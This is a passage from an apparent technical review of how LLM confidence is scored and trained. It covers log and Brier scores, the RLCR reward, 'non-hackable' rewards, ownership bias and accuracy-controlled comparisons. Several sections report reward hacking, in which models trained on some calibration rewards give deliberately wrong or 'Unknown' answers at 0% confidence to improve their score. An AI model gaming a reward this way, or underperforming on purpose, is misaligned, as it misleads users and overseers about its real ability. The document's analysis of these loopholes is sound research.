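The prompt could also rule out the extremes by asking for a whole number from 1 to 99. The log loss then can't exceed 4.6, and the evaluator doesn't have to alter the model's numbers afterward. A model that is 99.9% likely to be right would have to say 99%, but this adds less than 0.01 to its expected loss.

In a related test, Dai and Wang shortened the scale to run from 0 to 97, with 97 meaning absolute certainty. Gemini still gave multiples of five on 93.8% of answers. The paper's definition implies that this figure counts only values within the range. If so, Gemini gave 97 or more on at most 6.2% of answers, whereas it had given 100 on 68.4% with the ordinary scale. Much of its apparent certainty may therefore have come from the number 100 itself.

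This makes barring 100 look promising, but the test didn't include a scale from 1 to 99 or report log scores. The shorter scale also made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in all six models. Some models may also answer outside the limits. When Dai and Wang used an unusual scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave values well outside it on 21.2% of answers.

If token probabilities are available, an evaluator can replace the written number with an average over the digits the model might have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues did this for Qwen3-32B and got at least 630 different values on each dataset, compared with at most 12 for the written numbers. Their formula uses two digits, so the average can't exceed 99%. Averaging hardly changed calibration. The ECE was 0.234, compared with 0.235 for the written numbers.

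Averaging doesn't necessarily move confidence away from the top of the scale either. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that 65% to 94% of such averages were above 0.99 for Llama-70B and GPT-4o-mini. Recalibration spread them out without changing their order. But most commercial providers don't give access to token probabilities, and the result is no longer the confidence a user would read.

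### Reporting certain mistakes separately

Evaluators who keep the log score can at least choose ε before they see any results and publish it with the score. Choosing it in advance prevents them from picking a value that favors a particular model. A second score with a much smaller ε would show whether the ranking depends on ε, as it does for X and Y.

Separately counting the errors a model makes at 0% or 100% confidence doesn't require ε. For X, the report would list two errors among the 100 answers to which it assigned 100%. Readers can easily understand this count and judge how serious the errors are. The count also shows how little evidence there is, since two errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

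Answers at 100% should stay in the clipped log score, with the count reported beside it. If they were left out, a model could improve its score by stating 100% on the questions it found hardest.

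## Scoring confidence in an answer the model chose itself

When a language model answers an open question, its correctness outcome z depends on which answer it gives. The model can therefore switch to an event that is easier to predict, which a weather forecaster giving a probability of rain can't do.

A model that honestly reports the probability p that its answer is right has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p). Suppose its best answer has a 40% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 40% confidence has an expected loss of 0.24, but the model can lower this to 0.09 by giving an answer that has only a 10% chance and stating 10% confidence. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia and states 0% confidence, its loss is 0.

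This is a general problem. Take two answers that can't both be right, with probabilities p and q, where p is the larger. The difference between their honest losses is

p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)(1 − p − q),

which is never negative, because p and q add up to at most 1. The less likely answer therefore never has a higher expected Brier loss than the more likely one, and it has a lower loss whenever both might be wrong. The same holds for the log score, since q is always at least as far from 50% as p is. ECE has the problem too: a hundred wrong answers at 0% confidence have an ECE of 0.

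This is consistent with the proof that the Brier and log scores are strictly proper, because the proof covers which confidence is best for a given answer, not which answer to choose. In the threshold argument, the Brier loss counts only users' mistakes in deciding whether to rely on an answer. A wrong answer stated at 0% confidence is useless, but it has no loss because it misleads nobody.

A model trained only to minimize its Brier score can learn to give wrong answers with 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to 0% while its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00. Tan and colleagues saw the same collapse under both the Brier and log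 rewards.

One way to prevent this is to keep the reward from affecting the answer, as Rewarding Doubt does by holding the answer fixed. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the text after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but a reward applied this way can't improve the answers.

### Adding a point for a right answer

Damani and colleagues wanted to train answers and confidence together. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds one point for a right answer:

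reward = z − (c − z)².

Wu and colleagues reached the same formula by averaging over users' thresholds. Its expected value is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence is still c = p. An honest model then has an expected score of p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

The same repair, adding one point for a right answer, fails for the log score. A model that honestly states its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy. The slope, 1 − ln((1 − p)/p), is negative until p reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, where the expected reward is −0.31. The expected reward doesn't return to 0 until p is about 0.65. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the model does better with that than with its best answer whenever its best answer has less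 than about a 65% chance of being right.

The table shows the expected reward for an honest report. The last column doubles the Brier loss but still adds only one point.

| Chance of being right | Brier only | Brier plus one point | Log plus one point | Double Brier plus one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
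| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general version. Let a right answer earn λ points, and let S(c, 1) and S(c, 0) be the losses for right and wrong answers under some proper rule. When p rises slightly, the honest confidence rises with it. That change in confidence has no first-order effect on the expected loss, because the honest report is already at the minimum. The slope of the honest reward is therefore

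λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0),

and the reward never falls if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, so one point is just enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

The paper states its result for bounded rules, but the result requires a bound only on the loss for a right answer given with low confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer given with high confidence can be infinite. The log score does not meet this condition because its loss for a right answer, −ln c, grows without limit as the stated confidence c approaches 0%.

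A larger bonus also nearly solves the problem for the log score. With a bonus of λ points for a right answer, the expected reward for honest confidence falls as p rises only until p reaches 1/(1 + e^λ), which is 0.7% for a five-point bonus. If the evaluator clips confidence at 0.001 and 0.999, a bonus of about 6.9 points removes the problem.

RLCR changes how much the model gains from better answers. Raising the chance of a right answer from 2% to 6% adds only 0.003 to p², while raising it from 90% to 94% adds 0.074. Under a reward for correctness alone, each improvement would add 0.04. RLCR always rewards a better answer, but only weakly on questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

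### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and two thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then its confidence. The researchers also trained a comparison model, which they rewarded only for correctness.

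The table compares the two on ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six datasets that neither model trained on.

| | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | Brier score, correctness only | Brier score, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
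| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point, well within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the theorem is useful in practice, but the comparison model is easy to beat. Its ECE is equal to its error rate on every dataset, as it would be if the model always stated about 100% confidence. This is also why it looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it is right 91% of the time.

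Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a stronger baseline, a second 7B model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, this baseline had an ECE of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.22, close to RLCR's figures. RLCR did better on average over the other six datasets, with a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.27, and it doesn't need a second model.

Most of RLCR's improvement is in calibration. A model that stated its own overall accuracy on every question would have a Brier score of 0.235 on HotpotQA and 0.238 on TriviaQA, and RLCR scores better on both. On the other five datasets, this constant confidence would score at least as well as RLCR. Setting the constant requires knowing the accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows how little RLCR's trained confidence separates right from wrong answers on unfamiliar questions. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA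 and averaged 0.68 elsewhere.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result. Accuracy on three mathematics tests was 72.7%, against 72.9% with a reward for correctness alone, and ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same ECE as plain RLCR but a better Brier score (0.15 against 0.17) and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), so the abstract's claim that RLCR outperforms such classifiers doesn't hold on these tests. RLCR matched the classifier only after Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. That version's accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, partly because it put random numbers in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

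The gains also depend on the starting model. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

Two further tests separated the effects of the reward and the written analysis, and showed that the reward accounts for most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they prompted the correctness-only model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

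### Which rewards a model can exploit

Tan and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer can vary with confidence. They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, and call a pair "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

- Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- For any given answer, stating the true probability gives the best expected reward.
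- The expected reward for an honest report rises with the probability of being right.

In the weak version, the rewards may also stay constant, and other reports may score as well as the honest one. According to the paper's appendix, the first condition is redundant because it follows from the others.

The third condition removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If an honest model scored higher on average with a 30% chance of being right than with a 60% chance, a model with a 60% chance could give its best answer half the time, give nonsense the other half, and always state 30%. It would be perfectly calibrated and would score higher on average than an honest model that always gave its best answer.

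A proper rule meets this condition if the reward at 0% confidence is at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one. This is because the slope of the honest reward is f(p) − g(p), which is smallest at 0% since f rises and g falls as confidence increases.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right at 0% | Wrong at 0% | Non-hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | weakly |
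| Brier only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −1 | 0 | no |
| Brier plus one point | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Double Brier plus one point | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −1 | 0 | no |
| Log only | ln c | ln(1 − c) | −∞ | 0 | no |
| Log plus one point | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | −∞ | 0 | no |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0 | 0 | yes |

The hybrid passes even though its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%. Tan and colleagues also prove that, apart from constants added to f and g, a reward is weakly non-hackable exactly when it comes from averaging over abstention thresholds, as Wu and colleagues did.

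The evidence that models exploit the failing rewards had been limited. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. Under the log reward plus one point, the model almost always gave the invalid answer −1 with 0% confidence, and its accuracy was 0%. Under the Brier version, its accuracy was 34.4%. But the prompt had offered −1 with 0% confidence as an option. On HotpotQA, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of collapse. However, every question in that test included both relevant paragraphs, so the test could have missed a model that gives up only when information is missing.

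Tan and colleagues looked for the effect at different levels of difficulty. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with each of five rewards. The last reward divides the log term by 5.3, so the model has an incentive to fail only when its chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
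|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Brier plus one point | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Double Brier plus one point | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Log plus one point | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Reduced log plus one point | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 53.3% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, whose questions have some sources removed, the double Brier reward lowered accuracy by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, compared with training on correctness alone. The log reward lowered accuracy more, as expected from the theory. Under the log reward, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has the higher expected reward when the model's best answer has less than a 65% chance of being correct, compared with 50% under the double Brier reward. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered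 "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This behavior is difficult to detect if it occurs only on hard questions, because overall accuracy may still rise during training.

This is strong evidence that the loophole matters in practice, but the incentive doesn't determine what a model will learn. On the hard BigMath problems, a model that is right about a third of the time should score higher under the double Brier reward by giving up, yet its accuracy hardly changed. On ordinary HotpotQA, neither failing reward lowered accuracy by more than one point.

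Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good answers either. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the non-hackable rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training, but the Brier-log hybrid is an exception on DeepMath. Training with the hybrid gave accuracies of 33.1%, 22.6% and 29.2% on easy, medium and hard problems, compared with 53.1%, 39.4% and 41.9% for correctness alone. One possible reason is that the hybrid rewards improvement on hard questions even more weakly than RLCR does. At p = 20%, the slope of its honest reward is 0.22, compared with 0.40 for RLCR and 1 for correctness alone.

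Among the rewards that pass, the hybrid penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size, while RLCR's reward penalizes both equally. Tan and colleagues tested a range of such rewards and found that models were generally more overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence less. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which they attribute to the model's many badly formatted outputs.

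### When nobody trains on the score

A model is unlikely to give worse answers just because an evaluator will later calculate its Brier score. Models hardly adjust their behavior even when the prompt describes the scoring rule, so the problem of scoring rules encouraging worse answers matters much less in evaluation than in training.

Developers who choose prompts by Brier score alone can favor one that makes the model answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, and states these probabilities. Its expected Brier score is 0.165 and its expected accuracy is 65%. A developer then tries a prompt that tells the model to write "Unknown" with 0% confidence whenever it is less than 50% sure. If the grader counts "Unknown" as wrong, the expected Brier score improves to 0.045 while accuracy falls to 45%,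 so the developer will choose the new prompt. The same can happen when choosing between checkpoints of a model in training.

Evaluators need a rule for scoring answers like "Unknown" before they compare scores. ConfidenceBench, for example, counts a refusal as a guess at 25% confidence. Evaluators should also report accuracy beside the Brier score, which would reveal the problem with the second prompt.

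Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy combines the two into one number, the average of RLCR's reward. In the example, it is 0.485 for the first prompt and 0.405 for the second. A right answer earns one point in this score, which is the smallest bonus that closes the loophole. A larger bonus suits someone who gains more from right answers.

### Scoring every option

The evaluator can also avoid the problem by asking for a probability on every possible answer. Suppose a question has four options and the model believes they have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it picks one option and states a confidence, its expected Brier loss is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the last. If it has to give all four probabilities, the Brier score in its original form adds up the squared errors over all of them. An honest report then has an expected loss of

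1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.70,

and there is no easier event to switch to. A log score on the probability of the correct option works equally well here.

Open questions have too many possible answers to list, so *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has the model write its own list of candidates. Its HotpotQA prompt asks for fewer than five answers, always including "None of the above", with confidences that sum to 1. This format makes the model consider alternatives and prevents it from giving 90% to each of two incompatible answers.

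But the model now chooses the list, so it can use the loophole again if the evaluator scores "None of the above" as an ordinary option. It can name one absurd candidate at 0%, put 100% on "None of the above" and get a perfect score.

The evaluator can close it by treating the probability on "None of the above" as spread thinly over all the answers the model didn't name. The loss is then

1 − 2c* + Σ c_k²,

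where c_k is the confidence in each named candidate and c* is the confidence in the correct one, or 0 if the model didn't name it. Putting everything on "None of the above" now has a loss of 1, the same as knowing nothing. Honest confidences have an expected loss of 1 − Σ p_k², so naming likely answers always helps. The log score doesn't suit this approach, because its loss becomes enormous whenever the correct answer is missing from the list.

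If the model names only one candidate, the formula gives (1 − c)² for a right answer and 1 + c² for a wrong one. Both equal 1 minus RLCR's reward. The extra point RLCR gives for a correct answer can therefore be read as turning the score on a single answer into a score on a full distribution, with the remaining probability spread over all other answers. The forecasting prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* uses the same rule with a different zero point.

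RLCR also makes a model's confidences more coherent without asking for a full distribution. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they were above 1, but still closer to 1 than the totals from the model trained only for correctness.

Some benchmarks with fixed options still ask for just one probability. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents forecast real events from evidence available at an earlier date. For each question, the agent submits one answer and one probability, and the outcome measures (accuracy, Brier score and log score) use only these and the actual result. Of the 345 questions, 238 are yes/no and 46 are multiple choice.

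Scoring only the agent's confidence in its chosen answer loses nothing on a yes/no question. "No" at 30% means the same as "Yes" at 70% and has the same Brier and log loss. On a multiple-choice question, a single probability doesn't show how the agent divides the rest among the other options. If the score depends only on that probability and whether the chosen option was right, an agent can score better by picking an unlikely option and giving it a low probability than by picking the most likely one. Measuring accuracy would reveal this, and Chi and colleagues use accuracy as their main measure of outcomes.

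### Confidence in supplied answers

An evaluator can instead supply the answers and ask only how likely each one is to be right. The models then don't choose the answers, so several models can judge the same claims. But the results may not reflect the confidence a model would state in its own answers.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the four-option questions of MMLU, which cover 57 subjects. For each question, they placed every option in turn in the conversation, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. They then measured the model's confidence by the probability of the token "True", a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". They later repeated the test on GPT-5.2.

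The table shows how much higher each figure was when the answer appeared as the model's own. Higher ECE and Brier scores are worse.

| | Confidence, open models | ECE, open models | Brier score, open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 | Brier score, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.088 | +0.076 | +0.077 | +0.042 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.195 | +0.112 | +0.087 | +0.047 |
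| Phrases | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.252 | +0.222 | +0.113 | +0.095 |

The open models' stated confidence in the same answer was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. The effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2 it was 11 points, although the change in its Brier score was statistically significant only for the phrases.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They point out that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect and make models more confident in the user's answers. They suggest that a model trusts its own answer because it would otherwise have given a different one. That can't fully explain the MMLU results, because the researchers wrote the "own" replies and three quarters of them were wrong. The effect there must come from where the answer appears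 in the conversation, or from the wording of the question, which changed from "your answer" to "the answer".

The same pattern appeared on questions without listed options. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the open models stated 10 points more confidence in answers that were presented as their own, and their ECE was 0.08 higher. On an open-ended version of MMLU, the differences were 16.5 points and 0.148.

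Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. This takes little computation and no retraining, but the MMLU figures may overstate its benefit. One option in four is correct, so the confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% for the model's "own" answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's. When confidence is this far too high, anything that lowers it improves ECE. For stated percentages, ECE and confidence changed by almost the same amount, 0.179 and 0.181.

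A simple remapping of the confidence numbers could produce much of the same improvement. The paper would need to report AUROC or a similar measure to show that the new framing also helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones. Its plots of confidence generally show no clear separation between right and wrong answers.

The study is a good reason to test confidence in supplied answers separately from confidence in answers the model chose. The first test shows how well a model judges claims. If users will see the model's answer with a confidence beside it, the evaluator should score that confidence in the same conversation format. The evaluator should also account for the choice of answer, either by reporting accuracy or by adding the point for a right answer.

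## Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Two models that state the same confidence can get very different scores if one is right more often. Suppose a model states confidence q in every answer and has accuracy a. Its Brier score is

a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q),

which improves with accuracy whenever q is above 50%. A model that always states 90% scores 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.33 if it is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0 in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

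A large difference in accuracy can also have no effect on the score. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09, and so does a model that is right 10% of the time and always states 10%. The two models also have the same log score (0.325) and ECE (0), although almost everyone would prefer the first model's answers.

Raw scores therefore depend both on how often a model is right and on how well its stated confidence tracks whether it is right. This is acceptable when the goal is to choose a model to rely on. If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, that confidence misleads users whatever the reason, so the raw score on questions like their own, reported alongside accuracy, is a fair guide. It is harder to determine which model's confidence better tracks its correctness, and most of the proposed remedies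 are meant for that comparison.

### Controlling for accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that larger models and reasoning models look better calibrated partly because they make fewer mistakes. They compared eight pairs of open models or modes:

- Three pairs differ in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion.
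- Five pairs differ in how much the same model reasons before it answers: three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on or off, and both sizes of GPT-OSS at high or low effort.

The questions came from two factual datasets, FreshQA and TriviaQA, and three that need more reasoning, GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro. The datasets ranged from 198 to 2,841 questions. Yang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. They showed the model its own response and asked for a number from 0 to 100, they read the probability of the token "True", and they took the agreement among ten samples.

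Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the gap in accuracy correlated with the gap in ECE at −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so a bigger lead in accuracy usually came with a bigger advantage in ECE. Some of this correlation is arithmetic. The paper proves that if two models are overconfident in every bin and have the same mean confidence in right answers (μ₁) and in wrong answers (μ₀), the more accurate model's ECE is lower by the gap in accuracy multiplied by 1 − μ₁ + μ₀. If those means are 90% and 80%, a model that is 20 points more accurate has an ECE 18 points lower.

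The paper then compares each pair under three controls:

- Same outcomes: keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This kept 78% of the questions in the median case.
- Reweighting: keep every question, but give the more accurate model's right answers less weight and its wrong answers more, until its accuracy equals the other model's.
- Shared pool: have both models rate the same candidate answers, namely the ones that the two of them gave.

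The table shows the ECE of stated confidence on TriviaQA for three of the pairs.

| | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Same outcomes | Reweighted | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.328 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.7% | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.400 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 0.299 | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.1% | 0.189 | 0.183 | 0.295 | 0.188 |
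| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 45.3% | 0.452 | 0.396 | 0.452 | 0.403 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 60.3% | 0.338 | 0.402 | 0.474 | 0.325 |

The more accurate model has the better raw ECE in all three pairs. When the outcomes are the same, the two models in each pair have almost the same ECE. The less accurate model has the better ECE in two pairs after reweighting, but the more accurate model has the better ECE in all three on the shared pool.

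Yang and colleagues call it a ranking reversal when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after a control. Summing their breakdown by question type gives the following shares of the 40 combinations, all for ECE.

| | Same outcomes | Reweighted | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 58% | 53% | 28% |
| Probability of "True" | 25% | 48% | 33% |
| Agreement among samples | 33% | 28% | 48% |

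The paper's text emphasizes the highest reversal rates in particular settings. For larger against smaller models, the rate reaches 53%, for the ECE of stated confidence after reweighting. For thinking against non-thinking modes, it reaches 65%, but that figure is for agreement among samples with the shared pool. The paper's full tables match the 65%, with 13 Brier reversals in 20 comparisons, but for the 53% they show only five clear reversals and two exact ties in 15 comparisons. Some of the mismatch may come from the pair of GPT-OSS sizes. The controlled values for that pair repeat those from each model's comparison with its own low-effort mode, so they don't put the two sizes at equal accuracy.

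Many of the reversals are also small enough to be due to chance. Across ECE and the Brier score, 265 of 720 comparisons reversed, and 122 of those stayed reversed in at least 95% of the samples when the researchers resampled the questions. A stricter test required the raw and controlled gaps to both be clearly different from zero. Under that test, at least one control reversed the ranking in 26% of cases for ECE and 38% for the Brier score. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other. These results are good evidence that raw rankings often depend on accuracy.

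### What reweighting does to a calibrated model

When a control reverses the ranking of two models, the new ranking isn't necessarily the better one. In a simple example that is not from the paper, model J always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model K always states 60% and is right 50% of the time. J has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, while K has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.26.

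To bring J down to 50% accuracy, the evaluator weights each right answer by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. J still states 80%, so its ECE becomes 0.30 and its Brier score 0.34. K's scores don't change, so K now looks better calibrated on both measures. The control penalizes J even though J was perfectly calibrated, raising its ECE by exactly its accuracy lead over K.

This happens because the reweighted score is not proper. If an answer has probability p of being right, and right and wrong answers have weights w₁ and w₀, the expected weighted Brier loss is lowest at

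c = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

With J's weights, the best confidence to state is 50% for an answer with an 80% chance of being right and 69% for one with a 90% chance.

Forecasters faced this problem long before language models. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who makes the best possible forecasts and an "extremist" who always predicts far too high a value. Over all outcomes, the best forecaster had a log score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. On only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30. The researchers advise against selecting cases by outcome but see no problem in grouping them by forecast, as a reliability diagram does. They also found that the effect fades when outcomes are highly predictable. Similarly, reweighting does no harm to a model that correctly states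 0% or 100% every time.

Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong also selects by outcome. This control happens to leave J ahead of K, however their right answers overlap, but it can favor a model that is worse calibrated. Suppose model V always states 60% and gets only 30 of 100 questions right, all of which J also gets right. The control keeps those 30 questions and the 20 that both models get wrong. Accuracy on these 50 questions is 60%, so V has an ECE of 0 and J has an ECE of 0.20. Over the whole test, however, V is overconfident by 30 points and J is perfectly calibrated.

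Yang and colleagues justify the reweighting by analogy with studies that compare two treatments. If one group of patients is sicker, researchers can reweight the patients until the groups match. Here the model corresponds to the treatment, correctness to the patients' condition, and the loss to the result. Their main assumption, which they call "conditional exchangeability", is that the distribution of confidence among right answers, and separately among wrong ones, stays comparable when accuracy changes.

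If that assumption holds, the reweighted score estimates how the model would do on a harder test. It holds for J, which states 80% whatever the question and so would have an ECE of 0.30 on a test where it was right half the time. The control reveals this weakness, which J's raw ECE of 0 does not show.

The assumption fails for a model whose confidence falls as questions get harder, as it should. Suppose model U is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and states those figures as its confidence. On a test with five easy questions for every hard one, its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0. Reweighting the results to 50% accuracy gives an ECE of 0.21, twice K's. But on a harder test, with two hard questions for every easy one, U's accuracy would be 50% without reweighting, and its ECE would still be 0.

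The analogy is also weak because patients are sick before treatment, whereas a model's correctness depends on what the model does. If longer reasoning leads a model to get more answers right while it still states 90% confidence, that 90% becomes more trustworthy. Adjusting for accuracy would remove part of this real improvement.

The paper gives good reason to doubt that larger and thinking models are much better at noticing their own mistakes. It doesn't show that their raw advantage in calibration is false, and its recommendation to report the reweighted score by default seems a mistake. There is a stronger case for using the shared pool, because it keeps every candidate answer regardless of outcome and both models rate the same claims. But it scores confidence in supplied answers, and Yang and colleagues use it only as a diagnostic.

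### Skill scores

A skill score compares a model with a simple reference forecaster. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from prediction markets, uses a reference that always states the base rate. For confidence in a model's own answers, the matching reference always states the model's overall accuracy z̄, which gives a Brier score of z̄(1 − z̄). The skill score is

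1 − Brier / (z̄(1 − z̄)).

The Brier skill score is 1 if the model states 100% on every right answer and 0% on every wrong one, 0 if the model does no better than the reference, and negative if it does worse. In Murphy's decomposition, the score equals (resolution − calibration term) / [z̄(1 − z̄)]. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for programs that predict when a language model will succeed, uses a related rescaling by Winkler to compare results across models that differ in accuracy.

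| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | ECE reweighted to 50% | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, always states 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| K, always states 60% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| U, states 90% or 30% | 80% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The skill score puts U well ahead and gives J no credit. This is reasonable for comparing how well each model's confidence reflects its limits, because J's confidence reflects only its average accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103 on ConfidenceBench, but the accuracies and Brier scores that ffrench-Constant and colleagues published give them skill scores of 0.44 and 0.28 respectively. The human tester's skill score is 0.50. These results support their view that the most accurate model was not the best judge of its own answers, although with 200 questions the difference could still be chance.

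Skill scores divide by z̄(1 − z̄), which also rescales the penalty for an error in confidence. Confidence that is 10 percentage points off on every answer adds 0.01 to the Brier score. This lowers the skill score by 0.04 at 50% accuracy, 0.11 at 90% and 1.01 at 99%. MacKay concludes from this that there is no fair way to compare scores on sets of events with different frequencies. He also points out that a skill score can stop being proper when the reference depends on the actual results.

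A model can also raise its skill score by giving deliberately wrong answers. If J gave nonsense answers at 0% confidence to half the questions, its accuracy would fall to 40%, but its skill score would rise from 0 to 0.67.

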